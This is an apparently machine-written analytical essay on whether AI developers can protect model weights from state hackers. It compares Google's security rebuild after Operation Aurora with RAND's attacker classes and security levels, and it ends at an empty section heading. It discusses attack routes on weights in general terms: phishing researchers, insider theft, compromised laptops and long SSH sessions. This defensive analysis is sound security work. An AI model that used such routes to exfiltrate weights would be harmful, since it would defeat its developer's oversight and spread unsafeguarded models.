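# Can frontier AI developers protect model weights the way Google rebuilt its security after Operation Aurora?

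## What Google built after 2009, and what a thief of model weights wants

Frontier developers, here chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Each stores a finished model as a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. This makes the weights valuable to rival companies and even more valuable to states. Keeping a state's hackers out of a company is hard, and Google has tried for longer than any AI developer and published a good deal about its methods. After Chinese hackers broke into its network in 2009, Google spent more than a decade changing how its staff log in, how its servers run and who can access sensitive data. Whether AI developers can reproduce that work in a few years depends partly on how similar protecting weights is to the problem Google faced.

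### Operation Aurora

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that it had detected "a highly sophisticated and targeted attack" on its corporate systems a month earlier. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) traced the attack to China and reported the theft of intellectual property. Similar attacks had targeted at least twenty other large companies, in businesses from finance to chemicals. Google thought that a main goal was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that the attackers had mostly failed, reaching only two accounts and seeing subject lines and account details but no messages. The name Operation Aurora comes from references in the attackers' code.

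The announcement left out how the attackers got in. The reporter Nicole Perlroth later reconstructed the break-in in a book, excerpted in Literary Hub's *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google*. Several people in Google's Beijing office were using an outside Microsoft chat service, and each clicked a link in a message. The link led to a website in Taiwan that exploited a zero-day in Internet Explorer, a flaw that Microsoft did not yet know about and so had not fixed. The site then installed encrypted malware. From those few computers the attackers moved quickly through Google's network, into systems that an ordinary employee had no reason to visit. An intern spotted them because Google had just installed new alarms. The security team at first suspected another intern or a snooping insider. About 250 employees eventually joined the investigation. The evidence came to point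 to a group that worked under contract for the Chinese government. Mandiant, the security firm Google had called in, had encountered the group before.

What the attackers took is less certain. Google's announcement covers only the intellectual property and the two Gmail accounts, and the other claims come from unnamed sources. In 2010, Deccan Herald carried a report, citing one person with direct knowledge of the investigation, that the attackers had stolen Gaia, the program that controlled sign-in to almost all of Google's web services, in a raid lasting less than two days. The Japan Times (2013) reported, citing current and former US officials, that the hackers had also reached a database of court orders for surveillance. Those orders could have shown Beijing which of its agents the United States was watching, though it was unclear how much the hackers learned. If the Gaia report is right,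 that theft is the part of Aurora most like a theft of weights, because someone already inside the network quickly copied one valuable piece of software and left.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told a security conference that the company had concentrated on its outer defenses, and that attackers who got past them "had wide internal access" (Walker (2022) compares this to a candy bar with a crunchy outside and a chewy middle). One careless click in Beijing should not have opened a path to the sign-in system. Google set up the Threat Analysis Group, which tracks state-backed attackers, and Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws in everybody's software. But most of its response was a rebuild of its own internal systems.

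### The rebuild and its dates

Google described the new defences in papers and posts. The dates here are when those were published, so some of the defences are older.

- BeyondCorp, 2014. This is zero-trust access for staff: Google decides each request by who the user is and what state the device is in, and a connection to the office network earns no extra trust, as Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, explain.
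- Hardware security keys, as part of a login design that Google published in 2014. Ward and Beyer have staff present a second factor on top of their main credentials, and a hardware key is a small device that fills that role with cryptography that works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page gains nothing usable.
- BeyondProd, 2019. Google applies the same distrust to its servers: one service does not trust another just because both run in the same data centre, and machines run only code whose origin Google can verify, in the summary that Kaczorowski and Baker, in *BeyondProd*, give.
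- Binary authorization, 2019. Before a program starts on Google's servers, an automatic check confirms that it came from reviewed code and through Google's own build system, according to Google (2019).
- Titan chips, in the 2019 BeyondProd model. These secure a server from the moment it boots, and Brewer and Venables, in *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and BeyondProd*, list them as the base on which the verified code runs.
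- Insider controls, 2019, with an update in 2024. The aim, in Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, is that no employee acting alone can get at user data without authorization and a stated reason.

BeyondProd and binary authorization make up most of production lockdown, the term used below for rules that let only reviewed software run on live servers and keep staff from directly changing those servers or reading their data.

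The papers give only a rough idea of how long all this took. Five years after the intrusion, Ward and Beyer described the move to BeyondCorp as "well underway", with most of the work qualified for the new system and a long tail of awkward applications still to come. Kaczorowski and Baker write that Google was applying the same principles to its servers when it introduced BeyondCorp, so the production work began before outsiders could read about it in 2019. Google Cloud's 2024 text shows that Google was still extending binary authorization to environments the first version did not cover. "A decade" fairly describes the whole programme, but it doesn't show how long any one part must take.

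Google presents binary authorization as a way to protect user data from employees who misuse their access and from outsiders who have stolen an employee's credentials. Unlike a developer's model weights, that data consists of an enormous number of separate records, which Google's services have to read constantly on behalf of the people they belong to.

### Model weights

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result into a prediction of what comes next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, though the term usually also covers some that it adds. They start out more or less random. Training runs a vast amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that improves the predictions. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and they contain what the model has learned.

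*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes a model's weights as the product of all the developer's spending on data, research and computing. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, though newer models have long since exceeded both figures. A thief who takes the weights avoids that spending but, according to RAND, still needs two other things to run the model.

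One requirement is computing power. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), or less than a cent per thousand words. Running a model of this size takes many specialised chips, which rules out a hobbyist with a laptop but not a state. The other requirement is the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. This is a much smaller secret than the weights, many engineers have to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

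The developer's safeguards do not reliably survive theft. Filters on questions and answers, usage limits and the monitoring that leads to account bans run on the developer's computers, so a stolen copy comes without them. Other safeguards, such as a trained habit of refusing to help with a weapon, are in the weights themselves. Training created that habit by adjusting the weights, and a thief can adjust them again. RAND calls abuse of a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring" eminently feasible.

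The developer also cannot undo the loss. A company can replace stolen passwords, and it can change its login software after a theft so that the stolen version gives no access. But a stolen copy of the weights does everything the original does, whatever the developer changes afterward. The thief can also make more copies, and a single upload to the public internet makes the model available to everyone. By RAND's count, this has already happened once or twice to models that were near the frontier when they leaked. RAND cites press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. New models arrive every few weeks, so a stolen model may not stay near the frontier for long. That reduces the thief's advantage over competitors, but it does much less to reduce the harm from a dangerous ability, which the model still has a year later.

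A developer can't keep its weights on a disconnected computer in a vault, because they have to be in use to earn anything. RAND lists five settings in which they need protection: training, research, the developer's own internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations on another organisation's premises. But frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024, and a theft of that size is easier to notice or block than a theft of a few pages of code. Most people who work with a model also don't need to read the raw numbers, because they only send it questions and get answers. For these reasons RAND thinks weights are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets, and that seems right. The research ideas behind a model, by contrast, can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing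 AI Algorithmic Insights*).

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 study also gives developers and their critics a vocabulary for discussing how secure the weights are. Its team interviewed 32 people, including security staff at frontier developers, national security officials and specialists in insider threats. Using the interviews and published sources, the team listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. It included a vector only if there was evidence of real-world use, or if experts knew of unpublished cases or thought attackers were likely to use it soon.

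The 38 attack methods fall into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking. An attacker can run unauthorised code by exploiting a software flaw, or take over existing credentials by tricking an employee. It can also undermine the access system itself, for instance through a backdoor in the login software, or bypass it by finding a second, badly guarded copy of the weights. A fifth category is specific to AI and includes distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers without accessing the weights. The other four go beyond hacking and cover eavesdropping on networks or on signals that leak from equipment, breaking into buildings, tampering with products that the developer buys, and bribing or extorting people.

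In Perlroth's account, the Aurora hackers needed about three of the 38 attack paths on RAND's list: a trick link, a zero-day and the spread from one machine to the next. This matters when Google's rebuild is used as a model, because a developer that had closed every path those hackers used would still have most of the list to address. RAND warns that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another.

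RAND then sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions in full. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Example | Matching level | A measure that first appears there |
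|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1 | Login with more than a password |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A hacker group on a low-priority job | SL2 | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | A crime syndicate, or a disgruntled researcher | SL3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
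| OC4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | A standard operation by a leading intelligence agency | SL4 | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built over decades | One of the few top priorities of a most capable state | SL5 | Weights not in live use sit on a completely isolated network |

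The third row oddly pairs insiders with crime syndicates. An insider has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but starts with access that the syndicate would have to work to get. RAND groups them because a solid defence against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. This grouping means that a developer at SL2 does not claim to stop its own employees.

The step from OC4 to OC5 matters most for the question about states. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Aurora looks like OC4 by these descriptions, since a contract group used a good browser exploit in a campaign against more than twenty companies. Google's history is therefore mainly evidence about recovering from that kind of attack. It tells us less about how Google's defences would do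 against a state that had made one company's weights a national priority, and public records probably understate what states can do. RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Walker likewise recalls that other Aurora victims either had not discovered the attack or had not wanted to disclose it.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's definitions reflect this uncertainty. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most operations of the matching class, while SL5 requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim the same. Of the 38 attack vectors, eight were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or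 OC5, so a company that has worried only about criminals may never have planned for them.

In 2024 RAND also wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of that may be out of date, because RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility for running models that RAND considers buildable now with proven technology. The facility would require limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, which are very different from a public chatbot with millions of users.

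RAND offers its lists of measures "for informational purposes only" and states that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It defines the levels by which attackers a system can probably keep out. A developer that announces SL3 is therefore claiming that it can probably stop attacks by crime syndicates and its own staff, and that claim could be wrong even if the developer has taken every measure on RAND's SL3 list.

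## The argument that Google's model transfers, premise by premise

The claim that Google's post-Aurora model transfers to AI developers can mean three things. The first is that its principles apply to model weights, such as the rule that a request shouldn't be trusted just because it comes from inside the network. The second is that another company can copy Google's controls, such as hardware keys and checks on server software. The third is that a company with those controls will keep a state out, as Google wanted to do. Only the third would mean that the weights are protected, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

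### A principle accepted and a key lost

A company can accept a principle, build the matching control and still be breached by a state, as Microsoft was. In May and June 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The group had obtained a signing key, the secret that Microsoft's login system uses to sign the tokens that prove who a user is, so it could make its own tokens. Google has linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the hackers behind Aurora, according to *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel that investigates major cyber incidents.

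A company should replace such keys often, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft accepted this and had automated replacement in its business login system. It meant to do the same for consumer accounts, where staff still replaced keys by hand, but in 2021, after a major outage linked to the manual process, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. A key from 2016 therefore still worked in 2023, and because of a separate flaw it opened business and government mailboxes as well as consumer ones. The Board concluded that the key would have been invalid if Microsoft had finished automating replacement for consumer accounts.

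Google told the Board that it reworked its login system after Aurora. It replaces keys automatically where it can, and it records most tokens in a database when it issues them, so a forged token matches no record. The Board found that the other big cloud companies had also responded to the threat, each in its own way. Google looks good in this comparison, but the Board's description of its system comes from Google itself.

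### The argument and what would refute it

The case for expecting Google's result at other developers runs as follows:

1. Google's post-Aurora model resists state attackers.
2. A state that wants model weights has to use routes that the model blocks.
3. Other frontier developers can build the model in time.

If these premises are all true, other developers can keep states from stealing their weights. The narrower claim that developers can copy the controls requires only premise 3, and the claim about principles requires only a weak version of premise 2.

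A documented case of a state breaking into Google's core systems after the rebuild, despite defences meant to stop it, would refute premise 1. Premise 2 would be refuted if a theft of weights, or a realistic test attack, succeeded against a developer with Google's controls properly in place. The attacker might bribe a researcher whose job included reading the weights, or tamper with the chips. Taken literally, premise 2 is already false, because RAND lists armed break-ins and military takeovers among the ways to reach weights, and no login system stops those. A narrower version is worth testing, that Google's model blocks the routes a state would most likely choose. Premise 3 would be refuted if a developer with ample money and full management backing spent several years trying to adopt Google's model and still lacked the main controls.

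### Google's public record since 2010

Google is not publicly known to have suffered another breach like Aurora. RAND names Google among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, but its source for Google is a March 2010 news report about Aurora itself.

The most damaging evidence against premise 1 is an October 2013 Washington Post report that the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying entire streams of data from the cables connecting Google's data centres, and from Yahoo's too. The article, reprinted in The Tico Times as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), drew on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. According to one document, about 181 million new records came from the two companies' networks in thirty days. Google protected its data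 centres with guards, heat-sensitive cameras and biometric checks, and insiders said it had reason to think its private cables were safe too. But an NSA sketch showed where Google removed encryption from data entering its internal network.

Google said it was not aware of the tapping, and US officials would not confirm or deny it. iTnews reported in *Google blocks NSA by encrypting data on fibre links* that Mike Hearn, a Google security engineer writing in a personal capacity, said the traffic in the leaked slides was now all encrypted. That implies he recognised the traffic as real. Google apparently knew of the gap before the leak, since it approved the encryption work in 2012 and sped it up in June 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Google encrypts data amid backlash against NSA spying*.

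The taps show that three years after Aurora, a state was taking Google's data on a huge scale without Google's knowledge, by a route Google had not finished closing. They came before most of what Google has published about its rebuild, so they don't refute premise 1 as a claim about Google today. Developers have less excuse for leaving weights unencrypted in transit, because RAND already asks for that encryption at SL2.

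A theft in June 2025 was much smaller. Criminals copied data from a database that Google kept with Salesforce, an outside company whose software keeps track of customers. Google confirmed the theft in an update to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025), which also describes the method. The criminals phone employees, pretend to be IT support and talk them into connecting a malicious app to their company's Salesforce account. Google lost contact details and notes on small and medium businesses, which it called largely public information, and it soon cut off the thieves' access. The thieves were after money, and the database sat outside the servers that Google had spent years securing, so the case has little bearing on premise 1. It does show that Google's staff also work with systems that Google neither built nor runs. Insiders have stolen from Google too, including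 the engineer Linwei Ding, who took hundreds of documents on chip design. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, contrasts his case with the company's reputation as a leader in the field.

### What Google's silence is worth

Stealing data usually means copying it, which leaves the original in place and working. Unless the thief reveals the theft, the victim can learn of it only from traces such as logs or unusual traffic. Criminals often do reveal it. After the Salesforce thefts, extortionists contacted the victims' employees and demanded bitcoin within 72 hours. A state that has stolen something useful has strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

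Microsoft learned that its signing key had been stolen only after the State Department noticed strange access to its own email. The department had paid extra for a more detailed log and written its own alarm rule for it. The rule had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway. Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft. Nine months later, the Cyber Safety Review Board found, it still did not know how or when the thieves had got the key. Microsoft suspects that the same group took it in a 2021 break-in but has no specific evidence. If it is right, the thieves may have held the key for about two years. They were detected only because they used it against a customer that was monitoring its logs. Someone who steals weights, by contrast, can run them on other computers without touching the developer's systems again.

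Long delays are common in the cases that become public. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who worked on RAND's study, described the SolarWinds attack. Russian hackers hid a backdoor in updates to widely used software and then had about 14 months of undetected access to US government departments and large companies. *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that hackers downloaded a US organisation's entire cloud drive in late 2025 and stayed in its systems for several months. The report came out in November 2026.

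The absence of publicly known break-ins at Google since the rebuild is some evidence against frequent break-ins but almost none against a single one, which is all a thief would need to steal model weights. RAND's interviewees thought that few top-tier state attacks ever become public. For a rough calculation, suppose that one in ten does, each independently of the others. If states had broken into Google ten times since the rebuild, the chance that the public would have heard of none would be about 35% (0.9^10). If they had broken in once, the chance would be 90%.

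People familiar with Google's security disagree about how much credit it deserves. In one online dispute, a former employee who joined in 2014 argued that Google already outperforms governments. The former employee said that many companies have some version of each standard control, but Google has good versions of all of them and improves them every year. The former employee also pointed out that after North Korean hackers attacked Sony for making *The Interview*, a comedy mocking the country's leader, Google still offered the film in its online store, and there was no news of a successful reprisal. A critic replied that many parts of the US government could also withstand North Korea, which is far easier than withstanding every Chinese operation against a wide range of targets. The critic added that Google's own safety framework for frontier models had described its existing protection as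 industry standard, with something like RAND's SL3 as the next step up. The former employee thought "industry standard" understated the quality of Google's security.

The critic has the better case. A state that wants to punish a company for a film needs people to see the damage, so the lack of reported damage after the release is decent evidence that no reprisal worked, but much weaker evidence that no theft did. Showing that Google outperforms governments would not settle premise 1 either, because RAND's examples of severe breaches despite heavy investment include several US intelligence agencies. Premise 1 is plausible for attacks like Aurora, but nobody outside Google and the intelligence agencies has much evidence about whether it holds for an operation that a leading state treats as a top priority.

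### How weights differ from what Google was guarding

Premise 2 seems to hold for the early part of an attack. Someone stealing weights may well start as the Aurora hackers did, by tricking an employee and spreading from one machine to the next, and Google built much of its security model to stop this. The premise is weaker once the attacker reaches the weights. Google was protecting an enormous number of user accounts and a large code base, and weights differ from both in ways that sometimes help the defender but more often help the attacker.

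A small part of Google's user data can be enough to justify an attack. The Aurora hackers wanted the mail of a few activists, and Storm-0558 took about 60,000 emails from the State Department with a key that could have opened almost any mailbox on the service. A small part of a model's weights is close to useless, because the model can't work with most of its layers missing. This helps the defender, who can still stop the theft after it has begun. In one of the Salesforce intrusions that the Google Threat Intelligence Group describes, the victim cut off access after the thief had taken about 10% of the data. That is a real loss when the data is customer records, but a thief with 10% of a model's weights would have little he could use. The attacker has an advantage too, because one successful theft yields the whole model. Nevo estimated in 2024 that this would save a thief hundreds of millions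 of dollars or more, and a state can justify spending far more on that than on somebody's mailbox.

Weights also exist in many copies. One large model fills several accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and the developer repeats this setup until it can serve all its customers. An attacker can look for the copy with the weakest protection. The software around the chips is often poor as well. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the chips' built-in software usually goes unaudited, and that the documentation for some common machine learning tools warns against using them in a secure environment. Defenders do have a small advantage, because a machine that serves a model has one narrow job. At SL3, RAND recommends that any code that handles the weights be minimal and offer only simple forms of access. That is easier to achieve for a machine that answers prompts than for the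 many services that read Google's user data.

Encryption gives model weights only limited protection, because they have to be readable whenever the model runs. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts them with other very valuable files. The master keys used to certify websites can stay offline, split among several people who must combine their parts to use them. Cryptocurrency owners can also keep their keys offline, in "cold wallets." Where a key has to be online, a protected chip can use it without releasing it, but such chips perform only a limited set of operations, too few to run a large model. Google has to decrypt user data too, but a service that fetches one person's mail needs only that person's records. A model in constant use keeps all its weights in memory, which helps an attacker. Confidential computing, in which chips keep data encrypted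 in memory even during use, would reduce that advantage. RAND reported strong industry support for it, while OpenAI called the versions for AI chips "nascent" in 2024.

Google can also refuse a stolen key or token at its own servers, or let it expire. A developer can't cancel a stolen copy of its weights, so it has to stop the theft before the copy leaves. This difference again helps the attacker.

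Researchers' access to the weights may be the hardest difference to deal with. Few people at Google need to read users' mail to do their jobs, but the people who develop a model have to work with its weights every day. Nevo doubts that the head of any frontier developer has even 50 employees whom they trust with 98% confidence not to steal the weights. If 50 such employees could read the weights, the chance that at least one would steal them is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). With five, it is about 10%. This calculation assumes that each person decides independently, and the 98% is Nevo's guess, but it shows why cutting the number of people with access helps so much. In 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a group working towards SL5, said that some weights were still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which RAND rules out at SL2.

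Google's production lockdown depends on allowing only reviewed software to run. Researchers constantly need to try new code, and OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes their workloads as diverse and rapidly evolving. Premise 2 is therefore more convincing for the machines that serve a finished model to the public than for those where researchers build the next one. The research machines hold the unreleased weights, which OpenAI considers paramount to protect, so Google's approach is least suited to the machines where a theft would harm the developer most.

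## Zero-trust access and hardware keys against weight theft

An attacker trying to steal weights from a developer's research machines will often start by impersonating an employee, because employees already have access to those machines. Google defends against this mainly with hardware security keys and BeyondCorp, its zero-trust system.

### One access decision, step by step

Ward and Beyer give the example of an engineer who wants to open Google's code-review tool. Google already has most of the information it needs to decide whether to allow this. It keeps an inventory of the laptops and phones it has bought and manages, and only those devices can reach company applications. Each device has a certificate, a digital ID backed by a secret stored on the device. Another database lists staff and their groups, and is updated whenever someone joins, changes jobs or leaves.

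When the engineer opens the tool, this happens:

1. The laptop contacts the access proxy, a gateway on the public internet that stands in front of the company's applications, and presents its certificate.
2. The proxy finds no logged-in user and redirects the engineer to the sign-on page.
3. The engineer logs in with two factors. The sign-on system issues a short-lived token and sends the browser back to the proxy.
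4. The proxy now has a certificate that identifies the device and a token that identifies the person.
5. An access control engine checks that the person is in the engineering group and has a high enough trust level. It also checks that the device is a managed one in good standing, with a high enough trust level of its own.
6. If every check succeeds, the proxy passes the request to the tool. If any check fails, it refuses.

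The steps are the same in a Google office as in an airport, because the office network gives the laptop little more than an internet connection. The checks also run again at every request, which *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) lists among the system's three core principles. A laptop that loses its trust level therefore loses access even while its user is still logged in.

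Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *Design to Deployment at Google*, describe the inventory Google uses to set trust levels, which takes in about three million updates a day from more than 15 sources, including security scanners and software on the devices. To earn a high level, a laptop might have to encrypt its disk, run all of Google's management software and have the latest security patches. A laptop that lacks a minor patch may lose access to some applications, while one that lacks a critical patch, or whose antivirus software reports an infection, may reach only the services that repair it. A stolen laptop can reach nothing. Most changes take effect less than a second after they reach the inventory.

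The certificate only identifies the device. Google originally gave certificates only to devices it trusted, so having one was proof of trust (Ladenheim and King, 2019). But if certificates last a year, a new security requirement can take a year to reach every device, so Google moved the decision about trust into a separate system. This also makes a copied certificate less useful, because the inventory detects that the new machine's other details don't match and lowers its trust level.

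Google first tried four levels of device trust, but employees couldn't work out which one they needed. Most devices now have one of three levels: Untrusted, Basic Access or Highly-Privileged Access. Google can add further device restrictions for its most sensitive systems, which Ladenheim and King say cause little confusion because few people use those systems. An AI developer could add similar restrictions for any tool that handles model weights.

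### Why a fake login page fails

Many companies supplement passwords with a one-time code from a phone app or text message. The code isn't tied to a particular website, so if an employee types it into a convincing fake, the attacker's software can enter it on the real site before it expires. In *Security Keys*, Google's paper on hardware keys, Lang, Czeskis and colleagues assume that most users will fall for a well-made fake, and they cite successful phishing of accounts that used such codes.

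A hardware key replaces the code with a digital signature. Only someone with a private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. When an employee registers the device with a website, the device creates a pair of keys for that site alone. The site keeps the public key, and only the device can use the private one.

At each login, the site sends a random number, called a challenge. The browser passes the challenge to the device along with the address of the open page. The device compares this address with the one from registration. If they match and the employee touches the button, the device signs the challenge, and the site checks the signature against its stored public key.

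Suppose the real site is bank.com and the fake is bamk.com. The attacker can fetch a live challenge from the real site and pass it on to the victim. But the victim's browser gives the device the address bamk.com, which doesn't match bank.com, so the device won't sign. This protects even a victim who misses the misspelling, because the address comes from the browser. The attacker could ask the victim to register the device with the fake site, but that would create a different pair of keys, and the real site would reject their signatures. Capturing a genuine signature doesn't help either because, as the blog ImperialViolet explains, the next login will have a different challenge.

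Unlike most criminals, a state can also intercept traffic that crosses its borders and use a forged certificate to impersonate the real address, so the addresses match. To counter this, Lang and colleagues have the device also sign an identifier of the encrypted connection, where the browser supports it. The real site can then detect that the victim's connection ends somewhere else.

### Google's phishing result

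In July 2018, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported that none of Google's more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on their work accounts since early 2017, when the company began requiring hardware keys. Google's spokesperson made the slightly narrower claim that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers."

This is good evidence that keys stop ordinary phishing. It covers only about a year and a half, but Google's workforce is large and many attackers target it. If phishers had succeeded against one employee in ten thousand each year, Google would have expected about 13 takeovers (85,000 × 1.5 ÷ 10,000). It could have missed a few quiet takeovers, but probably not most of them.

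The result does not show how much the keys helped, because Google gave no figure for the years before the rule. Even with such a figure, the comparison would be unclear, since most of the company had already switched to keys by the end of 2015. Lang and colleagues, writing after Google had given keys to more than 50,000 employees, acknowledge that the security benefit is hard to quantify because it consists of incidents that did not happen.

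The result also doesn't cover attacks that need no fake login page. A hardware key would not have stopped the Aurora hackers' browser exploit. It also does little against the phone scam used by the Salesforce thieves, because their malicious app connects to the company's real account, so the login address is genuine and passes the key's check.

### An attacker phishes a researcher

A researcher at an AI developer may have an account that can open the research cluster, the machines on which the company trains its models. An attacker could email the researcher a link to a copy of the company's login page, at an address that differs from the real one by one letter.

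If the company uses passwords and app codes, the researcher types both into the fake page. The attacker's software enters them on the real page within seconds and receives a session token, the data that keeps a browser logged in. The attacker can then use the researcher's access from anywhere, including to copy weights if the researcher has permission to do so.

If the company uses hardware keys, an attacker who steals an employee's password still can't log in, because they can't produce the key's signature. This only holds if the company accepts nothing weaker. If the login page still offers a code as a fallback, or the help desk will reset an account for a persuasive caller, the attacker will try that next.

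The attacker could also infect the researcher's laptop instead of targeting the login page. Lang and colleagues assume that malware can steal any password or token on the machine. A token copied after the researcher has logged in may work on the attacker's computer until it expires, because the researcher has already touched the key.

If the company also checks devices, the copied token fails at the attacker's first request because the proxy requires the certificate of an approved laptop, which the attacker's computer doesn't have. According to *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016), malware can't copy the certificate's private key to another machine if the laptop keeps it in a protected chip. Device checks would also have stopped the original phishing attempt, even with app codes, because the attacker was logging in from an unapproved computer. A company that uses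 both hardware keys and device checks can make a mistake in one and still be safe from the fake page.

A forged token, like the ones Storm-0558 made, would face the same obstacle with staff applications set up like Google's, because it would identify a user but not supply an approved device.

The attacker can still send requests from the researcher's compromised laptop. These requests carry the right certificate and token, so the proxy lets them through until something lowers the laptop's trust level. This is more awkward for the attacker than having a copy of the token, because it works only while the laptop is on and the researcher is logged in, and the proxy logs every request.

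### What still gets through

A compromised laptop is the most serious remaining problem, because states are good at finding flaws that nobody else knows about. The trust level depends on what scanners can recognise and what the device reports about itself, so a laptop infected through an unknown flaw may look healthy. Google can react fast once it learns of a flaw, but an attacker can exploit it until then. When Google found a flaw in plug-ins that came with Chrome, it added a rule that sent anyone with an old version to update instructions, and the rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes.

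BeyondCorp would still have made it harder for the Aurora hackers to spread from the first few computers. They would have had to go through Google's proxy as one of the employees they had tricked, with only that employee's permissions. This restriction helps less when the victim is a researcher who works with model weights every day.

SSH connections also weaken the rule about checking every request. Researchers often use SSH to control distant machines by sending typed commands over an encrypted link, which can stay open for hours. Google wraps SSH traffic in web requests so that the proxy can check who is connecting and from what device. For remote desktop software, Cittadini and colleagues write that traffic goes through the proxy only once per session, because sending all of it through would cause delays. SSH presumably has a similar limit, since the proxy handles one long connection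 rather than a series of separate requests. If so, a single approved connection could carry a very large file.

The proxy is an attractive target because it faces the public internet and nearly all of Google's internal web applications sit behind it. Those applications trust the user information it sends, so a flaw in the proxy could expose many of them at once. Mistakes in the access rules are more likely than such a flaw. Google lets teams write some of the rules for the applications they own. Cittadini and colleagues expect some logical errors to get past testing, so they want engineers to be able to reverse a bad rule quickly.

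The proxy also makes only broad decisions, such as whether a vendor's staff may use a certain application. It may be unable to decide whether one person can change a particular file, so the application has to make that decision. Similarly, zero-trust access can admit a researcher to an AI developer's cluster, but the controls on the cluster's own machines determine whether the researcher can copy the weights. A researcher who has decided to steal them still has a healthy laptop and a genuine key, and so passes every check described here.

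### What a developer can copy

Anthropic had adopted much of this by May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures Anthropic introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model, lists logins with hardware keys, session timeouts, managed laptops, monitoring of device health and "context-aware access controls," the industry's term for rules that take the device and the circumstances into account. An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic wrote that many of its more than 100 controls follow the practice of other security-conscious organizations.

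The list doesn't show how completely the controls apply. Anthropic said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses," and an attacker needs only one application that skips the device check. It also put state attackers who specifically target the company, and insiders with access to systems that process weights, outside the scope of these protections. Admitting that limit is reasonable, because these are the people most likely to work from an approved laptop, either by taking one over or by already having one.

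Hardware keys are easy to buy. They follow an open standard, and a basic one cost $20 in 2018, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Google issued about two per employee, so a developer with 5,000 staff could do the same for about $200,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Staff are unlikely to object much. In the period that Lang and colleagues studied, 3% of logins with one-time codes failed, while none with keys did. Logging in with keys was also faster, and Google estimated that the switch saved its support staff thousands of hours a year.

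Developers can also buy device checks, including some from Google. Google's *Control access to apps based on user & device context* shows customers of its office software how to limit access to machines with a company certificate, up-to-date browsers that the company manages, or devices that a security company rates as healthy. A developer that buys such a product doesn't have to design its own proxy and access control engine the way Google did.

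A developer still has to supply accurate data. Osborn and colleagues describe typing errors in Google's records, missing information and repairs that moved parts from one laptop to another, any of which could lock an employee out. Such errors are much easier to manage in a smaller company. If 1% of the records are wrong and each locks out one person, 850 people can't work at a company of 85,000, but only 30 at a company of 3,000. A support team can fix 30 laptops by hand. A young company also has fewer old applications to adapt, and Ward and Beyer expected that part of Google's move to take a long time.

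Google's use of hardware keys therefore transfers almost completely to AI developers. Device checks transfer well too, but their value depends on how many exceptions the company allows. Google lets some devices keep their access for a grace period while they don't comply with a rule, and it may exempt developers who need an old version of Android for their work. At an AI company, researchers will often have the best reasons to ask for an unusual laptop or unapproved software, and some of them can access the weights.

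## Locking down the machines that hold the weights

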